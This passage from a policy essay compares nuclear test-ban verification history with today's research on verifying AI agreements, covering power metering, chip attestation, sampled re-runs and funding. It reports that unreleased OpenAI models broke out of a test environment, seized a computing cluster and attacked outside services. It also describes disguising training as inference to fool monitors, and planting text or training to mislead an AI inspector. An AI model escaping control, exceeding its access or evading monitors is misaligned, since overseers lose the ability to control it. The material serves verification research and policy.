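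### Who decides what is adequate

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher has studied such disputes since her dissertation, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990). In a later book, she follows the test ban talks from Eisenhower to Clinton and examines why arguments over verification persist, according to a bookseller's description. She also ran a US government task force on the comprehensive test ban treaty in 2000 and 2001, according to her CV (2026).

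Gallagher argues that "adequate" verification is a political settlement, reached when enough officials agree to stop asking for more monitoring. Governments want both to build up their own forces and to restrain their rivals, so some officials favour a treaty, others oppose it and many could go either way. They can all argue about verification without saying what they think of the treaty itself. On this view, new data will not end the argument if their real disagreement is about whether a ban is desirable.

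American officials and senators had access to much the same seismology, but they disagreed about how good the monitoring system had to be. In March 1959 the acting secretary of state, Christian Herter, told colleagues that Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence" from it. John McCone, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, objected that this was a new concept. Conservative senators wanted an ironclad system.

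The formal standard also became stricter while monitoring was improving. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* traces the American test of "effective" verification to Paul Nitze, a negotiator in the 1980s. That test covered only militarily significant violations. Secretary of State James Baker later added that monitors should detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

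The debate over decoupling, or muffling an underground test, shows how people can use a real uncertainty for political ends. In August 1958, while the Geneva experts were still meeting, Edward Teller, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, was arguing that a country could muffle a test. A month later he told officials that Livermore was especially interested in small weapons, and that a ban might permit any test the network could not detect. Carson Mark of the Los Alamos laboratory disagreed with him about muffling, but the explosion in the Mississippi salt dome later showed that Teller was right about the physics. Under a ban that permitted undetectable tests, the weakness he identified would also have exempted the tests his own laboratory wanted to carry out.

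The same uncertainty came back in 2026, when American officials said that China had decoupled its alleged test. A rough calculation shows why the claim is hard to refute. The formula for the old Soviet site in Kazakhstan gives a yield of about five tons of TNT for the tremor's magnitude of 2.75, although seismologists did not derive it from explosions that small. The 2012 Academies committee, as summarised by the Arms Control Association, thought that a cavity in hard rock would reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. The tremor could therefore be a hidden test of roughly 100 to 200 tons, but it could also be a few tons of ordinary explosive or a small earthquake.

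The committee thought that tests of 100 tons to a kiloton could help a country improve its weapon designs, so the worry has some basis. It also pointed out that a cheater could not be sure how much a cavity would muffle the explosion. That uncertainty is a problem for both the monitor and the cheater, although opponents of a ban tend to treat it as the monitor's problem and supporters as the cheater's.

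Researchers used the American chemical explosion of 30 September to study decoupling. NNSA (2026) linked the experiment directly to the accusation against China and promised that America would "never be outmatched" in detection. The measurements may well be good science, but they will do little to persuade anyone in Beijing unless the United States publishes them.

### What better science changed

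Gallagher's argument can be taken too far. Adequacy is not entirely political, because 35 years of seismology clearly changed the debate. In 1959 the two sides were arguing about explosions of up to 20 kilotons, while the present dispute is over a few hundred tons at most. Nobody can now seriously claim that a country could secretly run a programme of large underground tests. Opponents had to argue instead about smaller tests and more elaborate ways of hiding them, or about the reliability of the arsenal.

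The 1996 treaty also has inspection terms that would have been unacceptable in 1963. It guarantees no inspections, and a government that wants one must persuade 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council. The United States signed it, although it had once refused to settle for three inspections a year. Confidence in remote monitoring probably explains much of this change, along with the end of the Cold War. Ringdal and colleagues write that the negotiators exploited "a window of political opportunity" and drew heavily on the expert group's earlier work. Governments cannot create such an opportunity by funding seismologists, but they can have verification research ready when one arises.

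Science could never fully remove opponents' technical objections, because the negotiators chose to ban every nuclear explosion, however small. The National Academies identified this in 1997 as the source of the main technical difficulty. A treaty with a one-kiloton limit would have been much easier to verify, but supporters had good political reasons for wanting a complete ban. A limit would have allowed the nuclear powers to go on testing small weapons, which India and many other countries would have found hard to accept.

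### Comparing the cases

The table counts years of research from the start of the main programme, or from Project CLOUD GAP for warheads.

| Case | Research | State of the science | Political will | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underground tests, 1963 | 4 years | Detection fair, identification poor | Mixed in Washington; Moscow feared spying | Treaty left them out |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | 20 years | Good methods, and laboratories that had practised together | Strong from the late 1980s | Treaty in force since 1997 |
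| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | 37 years | Strong above about a kiloton, weak for tiny or hidden tests | Strong in 1994–96, weaker since | Signed but not in force |
| Warhead dismantlement | 63 years so far, with gaps | Working prototypes, but no proven way to confirm a real warhead | Weak | No treaty |

Warhead verification research has gone on for many years without leading to a treaty, which suggests that research alone is not enough. But the research has lasted so long partly because there is no treaty, since governments stop preparing for one once they have it. The warhead case also has the least finished science, so it cannot show what would happen if the technical problem were solved.

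Good verification science is not enough to produce a treaty. Seismologists were ready for a comprehensive nuclear test ban a quarter of a century before governments were, and the treaty has still not entered into force three decades after it was signed. Verification science is not necessary for every treaty either, because governments banned biological weapons in 1972 without any means of checking compliance. Some capability is probably necessary when a government fears cheating and insists on being able to catch it. The United States would be very unlikely to have signed the comprehensive test ban with the seismology of 1958.

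It is much harder to establish whether research makes agreement more likely. One counterexample can refute the claim that research always leads to a treaty, but a claim about likelihood needs many comparisons. These cases are also not independent, because the chemical ban and the test ban both followed the same improvement in relations between Washington and Moscow, and many of the same governments negotiated both. Governments also usually fund verification research when they are already interested in a treaty, so that interest may explain both the research and the agreement.

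The table also risks circular reasoning if it treats a treaty as proof that political will was strong. Earlier signs are better evidence. Before the chemical ban, the two superpowers exchanged data on their stockpiles, and before the test ban they stopped testing. With warheads, by contrast, the American and Russian governments abandoned the Trilateral Initiative just as it was preparing equipment for a real storage site. These signs support the view that politics decided the timing.

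More cases would help only if they included failures. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reviews 16 nuclear agreements, from the Non-Proliferation Treaty to New START, all of which governments concluded. A fair test would also need the negotiations that collapsed and the treaties that nobody proposed because checking them looked hopeless. If research has had a large effect, some of it may be in that last group, for which historians have almost no records.

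## What AI verification research consists of today

Some treaties are never proposed because checking compliance looks hopeless, and an agreement to limit AI development could become one of them. A small group of researchers is trying to prevent that. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a hardware company that builds verification equipment, dates the field to a 2020 paper on making AI development verifiable, published a month before OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. Researchers from OpenAI, Google Research, Stanford, Oxford, Cambridge and several think tanks wrote the 2020 paper. They wanted to borrow methods already used for other purposes in computer security, hardware and cryptography.

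The idea gained much wider support on 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by a later count from the blogger Simon Willison. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research done by AI systems. It did not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Fortune (2026) explains that a company slowing down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. The letter did not commit the companies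 to anything, so it is better evidence that they are worried than that they would accept inspections.

No treaty limits the development of advanced AI. According to IFP, an American policy institute, governments that wanted a reliable one today would probably have to carry out large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. Better verification methods might allow a narrower agreement that lets data centres keep running permitted work.

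### What would need checking

AI developers do two main kinds of work on their chips. In training, they adjust the millions or billions of numbers that make up a model, known as its weights, until the model performs well. In inference, they run a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Amodo gives three examples of claims that a company or government might want to prove:

- These chips run only inference, not training.
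- The model running on them is the one that passed certain safety tests.
- Training follows the code and data that the parties agreed on.

Inspectors would also need to know that the declaration includes every large data centre. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI depends on a complete and accurate account of what the chips are doing, even if the rules don't mention chips. For example, if a company promised to wait three months before using a new model internally, an auditor would have to confirm that none of the company's chips ran the model during that time. Lifland wants companies to slow down as soon as possible, but his point applies to any rule that a company could break on unmonitored computers.

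An underground explosion shakes seismometers in other countries, but a training run produces no comparable signal. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that outside observation is of limited use for judging what a country's computers are doing, so the country has to cooperate. This makes the problem more like verifying warhead dismantlement than verifying a test ban. Companies want to protect their model weights and their customers' data, and governments will use the same kinds of chips for military and intelligence work. Researchers concentrate on chips because inspectors can count and control physical objects more easily than data or algorithms.

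### Metering power and network traffic

Inspectors could attach sensors to an existing data centre. A power meter records moment-to-moment changes in the current the chips draw. During training, the computer repeatedly runs data through the model, calculates how the weights should change, and updates them. Inference involves only the first step, so the two produce different patterns in the current.

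A network tap copies the traffic passing through a cable. The tap could keep the traffic secret and release only a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the data. The operator then couldn't swap in a more innocent input later. Taps are still limited to small demonstrations. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports that engineers were weighing programmable network cards, which are easier to experiment with, against custom-configured chips, which are more secure. They were also looking for ways to handle encrypted traffic and to keep the taps from giving hackers a new way in.

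Power metering has gone further. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested it on a single Nvidia H200, an advanced AI chip. They clamped a current sensor around the chip's power cable and made five-second recordings at about ten million measurements a second. They tested 17 openly available models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three kinds of training, plus 25 other conditions, from sorting numbers to sitting idle. They recorded each of the 93 conditions ten times, for a total of 930 recordings.

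A program learned to sort the recordings into training, inference and other work, using 30 features such as how the signal's power was spread across frequencies. It was right 97 percent of the time on models it had not been trained on. Always answering "training" would have been right 55 percent of the time. The clearest clue was a drop in current during the weight update, probably because the update's speed depends more on the chip's memory than on its processors.

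Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways and made 680 more recordings. For each disguise, they trained a detector on the other three and tested it on the one it had not seen. The detectors caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time. The fourth disguise scattered small updates through a long stream of inference, and the detector caught it only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule that checked for the brief drop in current raised this to at least 98 percent, but they designed the rule for this disguise, so it may not work against a new one. In the examples they list, the disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, which would hinder a cheater, though one with enough chips could tolerate it.

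The experiment was much simpler than monitoring a data centre. It used one chip, and its inference tests only had models process text, not generate answers. Generating answers tends to leave a chip waiting for data from memory, so a real chatbot might produce more false alarms. Even if a meter wrongly flagged only 1 percent of five-second recordings, 10,000 chips used within the rules would set off about 100 alarms every five seconds. Inspectors would have to combine many recordings before accusing anybody.

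*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the rhythm of training in a data centre's total electricity use, but it uses simulated data because real measurements are lacking. AI researchers have no data comparable to the seismic records that anyone could order in the 1960s. Gargiulo and Kulp have made a start by publishing all 1,610 of their recordings, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which followed in November, studies the same kind of signal.

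A meter can also be used for spying. Gargiulo and Kulp cite researchers who have used physical signals from chips to reconstruct the structure and weights of models. A slower meter should reveal less and might still be accurate enough. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one measurement in 256, the program was still right about 95 percent of the time. If that result holds on other chips, a host could insist on a meter that physically cannot record finer detail.

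### Mechanisms inside the chips

Chips already report their power use, temperature and clock speed. An earlier study by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari, which Gargiulo and Kulp describe, used these reports to look for hidden training. Its accuracy averaged 98 percent across 20 kinds of disguise but fell to 43 percent on the hardest. The bigger weakness is that the operator's own software reads the figures, so the operator could make them up or replay an old set from a legitimate job.

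Designers therefore want the chip to produce evidence that its owner cannot fake. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. When a job starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with its key. An inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software. Nvidia already offers a feature like this, called Confidential Computing, but IFP says verification would need more robust versions.

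A government that wanted to cheat could take a chip apart in a laboratory and try to extract the key, which few commercial customers would do. Both sides would also have to trust the manufacturer, but neither China nor the United States has much reason to trust the other's chips. New mechanisms also would not cover chips that companies have already installed. Most participants at Cankaya's workshop favoured a design that avoids these problems by using separate devices, which engineers can add to existing data centres and which do not require trust in either side's chips.

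### Re-running a random sample

Inspectors can also check a declaration by repeating part of the work:

1. The operator declares what its chips did and supplies hashes of the inputs and outputs, which it cannot change afterwards.
2. The inspector picks segments of the work at random.
3. A separate group of computers, which both sides have examined and which can send almost nothing out, runs those segments again.
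4. Inspectors learn only whether the results match.

If a fraction f of the segments is false and the inspector re-runs n of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Share of segments that are false | 10 re-runs | 100 re-runs | 1,000 re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 percent | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 percent | 1% | 10% | 63% |

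If a fraction f of the declared segments is false, an inspector who re-runs about 3/f randomly chosen segments has a 95 percent chance of catching the cheating, regardless of the workload's size. If an operator declares a million segments and 1 percent are false, the inspector needs about 300 re-runs, or 0.03 percent of the work. A computer could make hundreds of these checks without anyone entering the building, whereas in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on whether a nuclear test ban should allow three or seven on-site inspections a year.

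The formula assumes that the operator cannot predict which segments the inspector will choose and that a re-run always exposes a false segment. Chips often round numbers slightly differently when they repeat a calculation, so inspectors have to allow small differences, and a cheater could try to keep false results within that allowance. If a re-run exposes a false segment only half the time, 300 re-runs have a 78 percent chance, rather than 95, of catching a cheater who falsifies 1 percent of segments. Tightening the allowance makes honest segments more likely to fail. If one honest segment in a thousand fails to match, 300 re-runs will wrongly implicate an honest operator about a quarter of the time.

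The inspector also cannot use the method to determine whether truthfully declared work was allowed. A company could declare its inference honestly and use the answers for forbidden research. The most serious gap is that the inspector can only sample segments the operator has declared, so work on a hidden chip cannot be sampled.

Amodo is building a pilot of such a system, with network taps on a rack of H200 chips. It is also working on ways to prove that a computer has wiped its memory, so that an operator cannot hide a second job there.

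### A trusted AI inspector

Some questions need judgement, such as whether a research project breaks the spirit of an agreement. Human inspectors could answer them by reading a company's code and internal documents, but few companies would allow it. IFP describes an alternative in which an AI system that both parties trust reads the secret material inside a sealed computer. The AI system reports something as brief as "the agreement was not breached", and the operators then wipe its memory.

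This resembles the information barrier used in warhead inspections, but the machine inside is much more complicated. Engineers can take apart a radiation detector and test it on known samples, but nobody can yet examine a model's weights and be sure how it will behave. Each side would therefore worry that the other had trained the model to overlook something. An operator might also plant text in its documents to mislead the inspector. IFP itself reports that in July several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. A government would need much better evidence that developers can control such systems before it let one judge a rival's compliance.

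### Finding hidden data centres

All these methods apply to places that inspectors know about. A government looking for undeclared data centres could use satellite images, heat sensors, spies and records of chip sales. Electricity use helps only a little. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts, which is probably too low because it misses many corporate and Chinese sites. The amount of electricity a data centre uses does not show whether it is for AI. There may be 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and at that size they also look like large hospitals or cold-storage warehouses. An operator could also avoid the grid by generating its own power.

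How much this matters depends on whether developers can train a powerful model across many small sites. Harack and colleagues want plans that would work in bad conditions, so they assume that developers can do this with little loss of efficiency. If that assumption is correct, counting chips from the factory onwards may be more promising than searching for buildings.

Nuclear inspectors compare a country's list of its nuclear material with their own measurements. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) considers an equivalent list of the hardware in each data centre. She rates its feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand one. She thinks a public database of open information about AI would be much easier, since researchers could build it without permission.

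### Who does the work and who pays

IFP says that "by some optimistic measures" barely 50 people work on technical AI verification worldwide. That is about three times the staff of Finland's chemical weapons institute in 2011. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, initiated the first workshop on verifying an AI treaty, which brought about 40 people to Berkeley for two days. They came from companies, universities, think tanks and non-profits, or worked independently. Cankaya, who took part, says the field is short of both talent and funding.

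The same few people also work on multiple projects, so a mistake they all share could go unnoticed for a long time. Kulp, for example, worked on the power experiment and co-wrote *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, it found little clarity about how to combine methods so that they cover each other's weaknesses without creating new ones.

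Much of the visible support comes from companies and non-profits. Amodo provided the chip for Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment, and Pivotal Research supported the work. There is some public money too. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a 2025 report on building guarantees into AI hardware. Equipment is expensive for groups of this size. According to IFP, one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million.

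Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed with racks of Nvidia H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the system, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Unlike the warhead exercises, the testbed has a team paid to try to cheat, and the company that built the equipment does not decide what to reveal.

Hardly any of this work involves China. Cankaya writes that the workshop's participants found essentially no community in mainland China working on verification for AI treaties. Soviet experts helped design the seismic network, but Chinese officials would have no such experience with AI verification equipment and could reasonably suspect devices that American companies had designed alone.

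### How soon it could work

Harack and colleagues compared what governments could verify today with what they might verify after five years of serious effort. They rated rules on computation in data centres "no" today and "yes" after five years, and detecting and responding to an AI emergency "no" today and only "maybe" after five years. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to verify after five years. One scheme for data centres would need special-purpose verification hardware on site and a separate data centre that both sides had checked, where computers could examine secret information.

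Scher and Thiergart (2024) likewise write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible. They are still hopeful, because more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace missing technology. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, so the two reports are not independent.

The current effort, fifty people with borrowed equipment, is probably not the serious effort that Harack and colleagues had in mind. A five-year programme starting now would end in late 2031, and Vela Uniform's early promise of results within two years is a reason to treat such estimates with caution. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028. They may be wrong, but governments that wanted an agreement by 2028 would probably have to let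 foreign inspectors into their data centres, because the verification technology would be unfinished.

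## Designing a public programme for AI verification

Governments could get workable AI verification sooner by funding it, and three proposals from 2026 describe how. The most detailed is for the United States, and the other two are for Australia and Britain.

### Three proposals

IFP, the Institute for Progress, wants the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a consortium jointly with the AI industry. The consortium would decide which claims about AI work need checking and by what date, and would give grants to technical teams. It would also organise four things:

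- Testbeds: AI companies and cloud providers would donate hardware for researchers to tamper with and break.
- Small prizes: philanthropists would pay for solutions to well-defined problems, such as recognising disguised training from a chip's power use.
- A larger contest: each team would run a small computing cluster, make mock agreements with the others, and win money for cheating undetected or for proving that somebody else had cheated.
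- A pilot data centre: companies would combine the separate devices in one building, and intelligence agencies would look for ways to evade them.

Some evidence suggests that small prizes suit this kind of problem. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model, but generating the proof takes far too much computing for large models. ZPrize, an industry-funded competition, paid out more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge methods, and IFP reports average gains of 2.3 to 11.3 times.

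Outside the consortium, DARPA would pay for working prototypes and the National Science Foundation for the underlying science. The foundation has already set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for a new kind of research organisation, so it could start without a new vote in Congress.

IFP says the DARPA programme would follow the precedent of Vela, which began before the 1963 test ban. IFP describes Vela as a project to verify Soviet compliance with that treaty, but the treaty did not cover the underground tests that Vela Uniform studied. Vela's actual history supports IFP's case better than this description does, because IFP also wants to fund research before an agreement exists.

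The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes that Australia's Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office and its new AI Safety Institute define a verification research programme together and open it to universities, start-ups and data-centre operators. The Office researches nuclear and chemical verification, while the AI Safety Institute has contacts with AI companies but no verification mandate. Australia has no frontier AI developer, so it would have less reason to go easy on its own companies during an inspection or to steal a rival's methods. It also hosts 21 facilities of the nuclear test ban's monitoring network, the third most of any country.

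Tom Milton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* calls for a verification team in the British government's AI Security Institute. The team would start by reviewing other people's pilots, then fund outside groups and host joint experiments with companies and foreign governments in 2027. Milton points out that Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to see whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. He runs Amodo, which could receive some of the money, and he acknowledges that he is promoting his own business.

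### What governments have paid for so far

No government appears to have announced money specifically for verifying AI agreements. The nearest commitments are for related work.

On 24 October 2026 the British government promised the AI Security Institute an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The stated purposes are testing AI systems, research and technical standards. Ministers could choose to fund verification under the last two. The institute says it already had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Australia's institute is much smaller, with A$29.9 million over four years.

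IT Brief UK's *CommonAI wins GBP £16m grant for new AI inference lab* (2026) reports that Britain's research agency ARIA has given an initial £16 million, out of a planned £50 million, to a laboratory inside working data centres. Although the laboratory studies how to run AI models at scale, it is a useful precedent because a public funder has placed researchers where the equipment is.

In the United States, DARPA has asked universities about taking part in AI Forge, a programme whose themes include interpretability, the study of how AI models reach their answers. Interpretability research might eventually help with an AI inspector, but AI Forge is not a treaty programme.

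Companies are also offering computing power. Nvidia has pledged $250 million worth over five years to British AI safety researchers, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research*. Cloud companies would supply it, and someone who rents a chip remotely normally can't clamp a sensor around its power cable, so most verification researchers would need a different kind of help.

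### How big was Vela in today's money?

In 1961 Vela Uniform was spending about $66 million a year, including money for planned nuclear explosions that the government postponed. That is about $730 million a year in today's money. The US consumer price index averaged 29.9 in 1961 and about 322 in 2025, so prices have risen about elevenfold, assuming another 3 percent for 2026. Spending on seismology averaged about $20 million a year over the 1960s, or roughly $210 million today.

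The next table shows the estimated cost of a field of 50 people. The hardware prices follow IFP, which thinks an ideal prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars. The staff cost, quantities, running costs and three-year equipment life are assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 researchers and engineers | $400,000 each, with overheads | $20 million |
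| One prototyping cluster | $30 million | $10 million |
| Four racks for outside teams and attackers | $3 million each | $4 million |
| 15 servers for universities | $300,000 each | $1.5 million |
| Electricity, space and technicians | | $4.5 million |
| Total | | $40 million |

Funding the whole existing field, with proper equipment, would therefore cost about 5 percent of Vela Uniform's 1961 rate and a fifth of what that programme actually spent on seismology. Milton estimates that total spending so far on technical research for verifying international AI agreements is less than £15 million. A programme with $40 million a year would spend about twice that in its first year.

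With 300 people and five times as much equipment, the cost would rise to $220 million, close to Vela's average spending on seismology. A sponsor could not sensibly spend that much right away, because a field of 300 people does not yet exist.

A pilot data centre would be an additional cost. IFP doesn't price one, but it cites a RAND estimate for a data centre with a different aim, protecting AI models from theft. RAND estimated $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a full-scale version. A large pilot could therefore cost more than the rest of the programme, a risk the big seismic arrays also posed, so it needs its own budget.

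### Can a sponsor find the people and the equipment?

Milton counts only about 15 full-time engineers working on AI verification and fewer than a dozen projects worldwide. Recruiting more engineers may be harder than recruiting seismologists was for Vela, because AI companies pay far more than a research grant can. Vela did not have to compete with oil companies to educate seismologists in 1960.

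The AI Security Institute is the best evidence against this worry, since it hired its technical staff in three years and drew some of them from American AI developers. Its Alignment Project gives outside researchers grants, computing and mentoring from the institute's scientists for work on making AI systems behave as intended, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A verification programme could offer the same support, and could also recruit cryptographers and hardware security engineers who have never worked on AI.

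Access to equipment is a more awkward problem. AI chips are in private buildings, and their owners can end an experiment that embarrasses them. The companies that donate hardware are also the ones inspectors would one day have to check.

A sponsor can buy a few racks for early research, but to learn how to monitor a full-size data centre, it needs operators to volunteer theirs. According to the Lowy Institute, Australia has 160 data centres and 90 more in development, and builders could design monitoring instruments into the new ones. A leading AI company could ease others' commercial fears by volunteering first. When other countries worried that nuclear inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage, the nuclear-weapon states volunteered to accept inspections of their own commercial plants. Any agreement with a host company should give researchers a written right to publish failures.

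### Can it be ready in time?

Vela Uniform took most of a decade to produce results. An AI verification programme would have about two years if AI companies are right that research will be fully automated by 2028. In a simple forecast, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that more than 99 percent of AI research tasks could be automated by 2032.

A public programme could start with devices that engineers can add to existing data centres. Cankaya describes such a system for rival states in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, but the paper is a working draft, and Cankaya asks specialists to point out its mistakes. The programme could also use AI to do some of the research. IFP reports that on one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time managed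 23 percent. AI systems could probably also work quickly when searching for ways to disguise violations and writing software to detect them. They would do much less to speed up building hardware and physically attacking it to test its security, and Beijing might not welcome an inspection tool designed by an American company's model.

AI training also changes over time in ways that earthquakes do not. IFP says that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability may be falling at least tenfold a year. Suppose an agreement requires developers to declare any training run above 10²⁶ calculations. At that rate, a model that needed that much computing in 2026 would need 10²⁵ calculations in 2027 and only 10²³ in 2029, so developers could soon produce it without declaring anything. New chips and training methods would make verification harder still.

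A programme can cope with some of this by measuring things that change slowly, such as the number of chips, their electricity use and the traffic between them. The parties could also revise the threshold every year. But no instrument will help if dangerous work eventually needs so little computing that it fits in an ordinary office. In that case, verification might gain a few years, and a sponsor should judge whether that is worth $40 million a year. It probably is, given how much more the companies are spending to develop the technology.

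### Cheating and the lack of a natural signal

Seismologists never had to worry seriously about anyone tampering with an earthquake, although a state could muffle a nuclear explosion. AI verification devices would be more exposed to tampering because they would sit in buildings controlled by the party being monitored, which might be a government with excellent hackers.

IFP's contest between teams would expose many weaknesses early, but IFP concedes that no mock contest could match what a hostile state could do. It suggests that a panel also look for attacks that contestants would not attempt, such as blackmailing an employee or planting a flaw in a chip before delivery. Even then, the sponsor would know only which attacks had failed so far.

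*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a more basic objection. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. No comparable method can predict what harm an AI system might do, and experts would not all accept the evidence from interpretability research. This is a good reason not to begin with a treaty on model capabilities, but it is a weaker objection to rules about chips, because electric current and network traffic are also physical quantities.

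### What could take the place of plate tectonics?

Many seismologists used Vela's instruments because they wanted to study the Earth. AI verification has not yet produced a discovery that would attract people with no interest in treaties.

AI verification has possible customers. A business that pays for a particular AI model may want proof that the supplier is not running a cheaper one. Companies could also use it to prove to each other that they had kept dangerous virology data out of their training, a precaution that is costly for any one of them to take alone. Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that such tools could make rules for AI credible without requiring states or firms to expose their secrets.

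Commercial demand would keep engineers employed between negotiations, as earthquake research did for seismologists. Unlike research on plate tectonics, however, a company's best results may stay secret, and a foreign government cannot check secret results. Faster zero-knowledge proofs look more promising because they interest cryptographers for their own sake, and ZPrize made every entry public. A sponsor could fund work on open problems of this kind that would also help verification.

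### Would a rival believe it?

IFP acknowledges that American government involvement might lower other governments' confidence in the technology. It says those governments would ideally take part in the research, or at least be able to see it, but concludes that speed probably matters more than international support.

The seismic record suggests that the United States should not develop verification technology without China, because Soviet experts had helped design the network that Moscow later accepted. An American prototype saves no time if China will not allow it into a data centre. Waiting for Beijing's approval before doing anything would be just as bad. A sensible compromise would be to start at once, publish the designs, and let Chinese laboratories build and attack their own copies. The two governments should begin with a separate recommendation from IFP, which is to use their AI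 risk dialogue to discuss which technologies each side would use.

Smaller countries could help. According to the Lowy Institute article, China is unlikely to see Australia as neutral because it is an American ally. Norway faced the same difficulty as a NATO member, but it invited Soviet and Chinese scientists to visit its seismic arrays. An Australian programme that also invited foreign scientists could be more persuasive than a purely American one.

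### Daley's argument that better monitoring can backfire

Daley doubts that the problems of verification can be solved one at a time. He asks readers to imagine an agreement in which the United States and China each declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. The agreement would give each country warning of what the other is doing without requiring either to stop training.

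He argues that American monitors need detailed records to be sure that China is declaring everything. Those records may also reveal how Chinese companies train their models or where their systems are vulnerable, so China limits access. Limited access leaves some uncertainty, which American opponents of the agreement use to demand more detailed records, and the cycle repeats. Better AI makes the problem worse because it finds both more violations and more secrets in the same data.

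A host might accept a slow power meter today, for example, because nobody can extract a model's design from its recordings. But the inspectors could keep those recordings, and the host has to guess what software will be able to extract from them in 2030. If the host insists on a slower meter, detection becomes less reliable, which gives critics in the other country a new complaint.

Daley takes part of this argument from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because openness about compliance also exposes weaknesses. The history of the test ban partly supports Daley, since the American standard for verification became stricter as seismology improved. But better data probably also helped reduce the number of inspections Washington asked for. Seismometers could do this because they worked from outside the country being monitored. AI monitors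 mostly can't work from outside, so Daley's circle is a greater danger for AI than it was for nuclear tests. The circle is not inevitable, though, because research funding can produce devices that give the same accuracy with less data, which would weaken it.

The agreement he imagines includes several safeguards:

- A technical secretariat, which both countries govern, receives only narrowly specified records.
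- Operators keep those records in a form that shows any tampering, and the secretariat compares them with lists of chips.
- Inspectors ask for managed access only when the evidence suggests a violation.
- The parties decide beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it.

The last of these matters most for the demand side of the circle, because a standard that both governments have signed is harder to raise, though a determined senator could still push for a stricter one. Daley also says that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. A country that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to give its rival any warning.

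IFP estimates the American lead in AI at about eight months and wants to extend it to more than two years through export controls and other measures, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. A longer lead might allow more time for safety work, but it might also make an agreement less likely by persuading Washington that it does not need one and Beijing that the Americans are not serious about one.

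An agreement also has to settle how inspections start. A June article in AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, notes that states have historically not requested formal challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful patron. It proposes a new organisation in which unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically. A September article in AMC Insights (2026) ranks depth of access and triggers as the features of an agreement that matter most when cheating is likely.

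Automatic triggers would keep politics out of decisions to inspect only if false alarms were very rare. The world has at least 335 data centres above 10 megawatts. If each set off one false alarm a year, inspectors would have to carry out at least 335 unnecessary inspections a year, and governments would soon switch the system off. A research programme can measure the false alarm rate before governments write automatic triggers into a treaty.

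### Baker's lessons from nuclear inspections

Baker (2023) is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He compared the verification of nuclear non-proliferation, arms reductions and test bans. In each area, the strongest system that states had widely adopted had no known major failure, though weaker earlier systems did fail.

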